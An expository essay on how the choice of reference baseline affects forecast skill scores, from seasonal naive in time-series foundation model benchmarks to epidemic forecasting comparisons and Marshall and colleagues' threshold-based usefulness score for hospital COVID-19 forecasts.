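Benchmarks for time-series foundation models mostly use seasonal naive as their reference, and they treat it as a minimum. *Statistical Baselines*, the notes to TS-Arena's public leaderboard for these models, describes four simple references as a floor. It treats a loss to seasonal naive as a reason to suspect that the model is configured wrongly for the series' frequency or horizon, or that the data are faulty. Seasonal naive is useful for detecting these problems, but it isn't a good measure of how much a model that beats it has learned.

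Suppose a model's CRPS is 0.46 times that of seasonal naive, as a geometric mean over many series. How impressive this 54% reduction on a typical series is depends on whether the reference has a spread. If seasonal naive repeats the bakery's sales from last Saturday as a single number, its expected CRPS is the average distance between two Saturdays' sales. Forecasting the distribution of past Saturday sales scores exactly half of that, whatever the distribution's shape. A record of past sales is therefore enough to reach a ratio of 0.50, and 0.46 is only 8% better.

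The distribution of past Saturdays has a ratio of 0.71 against seasonal naive with the right spread, as in the earlier example, so a model at 0.46 is 35% better than that distribution. Readers therefore need to know how the benchmark turned seasonal naive into a distribution before they can interpret the model's ratio. Real series also drift, and where they do, past Saturdays are a weaker forecast than in this example and 0.46 is a stronger result.

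A stronger reference would raise every model's average ratio but usually not change their order, since benchmarks such as *fev-bench* average the ratios geometrically. If the new reference's errors were 30% lower on every series, 0.46 would become 0.66 and a rival's 0.50 would become 0.71. The order can change when a model fails on some tasks and is given the reference's error there, which makes its ratio 1. Suppose model A has a ratio of 0.46 on all 100 tasks, and model B has 0.44 on 95 tasks and crashes on five. B leads by 0.458 to 0.460. Against a reference with errors 50% larger, A would lead by 0.307 to 0.312, because B's ratio would stay at 1 on the five failed tasks while all the other ratios fell.

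Readers of a leaderboard usually want to know how the models rank, and seasonal naive is an adequate reference for that. For someone deciding whether to replace an existing method with a foundation model, the useful reference is the existing method.

### One reference, the strongest, or several

Epidemiologists who run these comparisons don't agree on a rule for choosing the reference. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* acknowledges that the choice affected its scores and that the right choice for an epidemic is not obvious.

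The reasons for keeping one fixed reference are mostly practical. It is easy to recompute and explain, and nobody can tune it to favour a particular model. The FluSight results give reason to doubt the usual further claim that a fixed reference keeps years comparable. The same recipe is harder to beat in some seasons than in others, and all eleven models that qualified twice improved relative to it at the same time.

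By contrast, *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a set of guidelines known as EPIFORGE 2020, recommends that researchers justify their comparison model. Where a published model has clearly improved on simpler ones for the same kind of target, the guidelines recommend comparing with that model as far as possible. This stricter test keeps researchers from claiming success every year for beating the same easy reference. But the guidelines acknowledge that a new pathogen may have no such published model.

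The strongest simple reference can't be identified until the outcomes are known, and picking the best one afterwards overstates how good it was. If ten references were equally good and the mean score of each varied independently by chance with a standard deviation of 3%, the best of the ten would look about 4.6% better than it is, on average. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the reference on data from earlier seasons. Manokhin proposes a rule that needs no training and selects between two references at each horizon. It keeps most of the strictness of comparing with the strongest reference, without a choice after the fact.

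Using several references avoids having to choose one and can show where a model's skill comes from. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* used three. The first carried the last observation forward with the same spread at every horizon, the second continued the growth between the last two observations, and the third was an exponential smoothing model. If weekly cases rose from 100 to 120, the first would predict 120 for each of the next two weeks, and the second would predict 144 and then 173. A model that beats only the first may have captured only the fact that the epidemic was growing. Near a peak, the second performs much worse than the first, so neither is the strongest throughout a wave.

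Only the first of the three was in the study's registered plan. The researchers added the others once they saw a need for comparisons that were simple but not completely naive, and they disclosed this. The disclosure matters because each extra reference is another chance to find one that a favoured model beats. Researchers can keep most of the benefit of several references by naming one in advance as the main one and publishing the scores of the rest beside it.

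The CDC could do this for influenza with very little extra work, because its *Flusight-baseline* code already builds a seasonal reference alongside persistence. If every model gained on persistence from one season to the next but not on the seasonal reference, persistence had probably become easier to beat. If the models gained on both, improvement would be the more likely explanation, though a season unlike any in the record could also weaken both references.

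Comparing forecasts with a reference, whichever one is chosen, doesn't show whether they are good enough for a hospital to act on. A model can beat persistence by 30% and still miss by more beds than the hospital can find. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) replaces the reference with a threshold δ, the size of error at which a forecast stops being useful. The penalty for a single-value forecast is the absolute error divided by δ, capped at 1, and the score for intervals extends the same idea.

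They tested it on forecasts of COVID-19 patients in 42 Maryland hospitals, setting δ to each hospital's typical daily change in COVID-19 beds multiplied by the number of days ahead. For a hospital that can add or remove two beds a day, a forecast that is off by seven beds gets the full penalty of 1 if made two days ahead, but only 0.25 if made two weeks ahead, because the hospital has time to adjust. So the longer-range forecast may count as more useful, although its errors are usually larger.

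The cap makes the score improper, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a hospital's forecaster sees an 85% chance of 20 patients and a 15% chance of 100, with δ at 28. The forecaster's true 80% interval runs from 20 to 100 and receives a penalty of 0.29 whichever happens. An interval containing only the number 20 receives a penalty of 0 with 85% probability and 1 otherwise, an average of 0.15. The forecaster therefore scores better on average by leaving out the surge, the outcome the hospital most needs to know about. For this reason, Marshall and colleagues intend the score for evaluating past forecasts and advise against using it to rank competitors.
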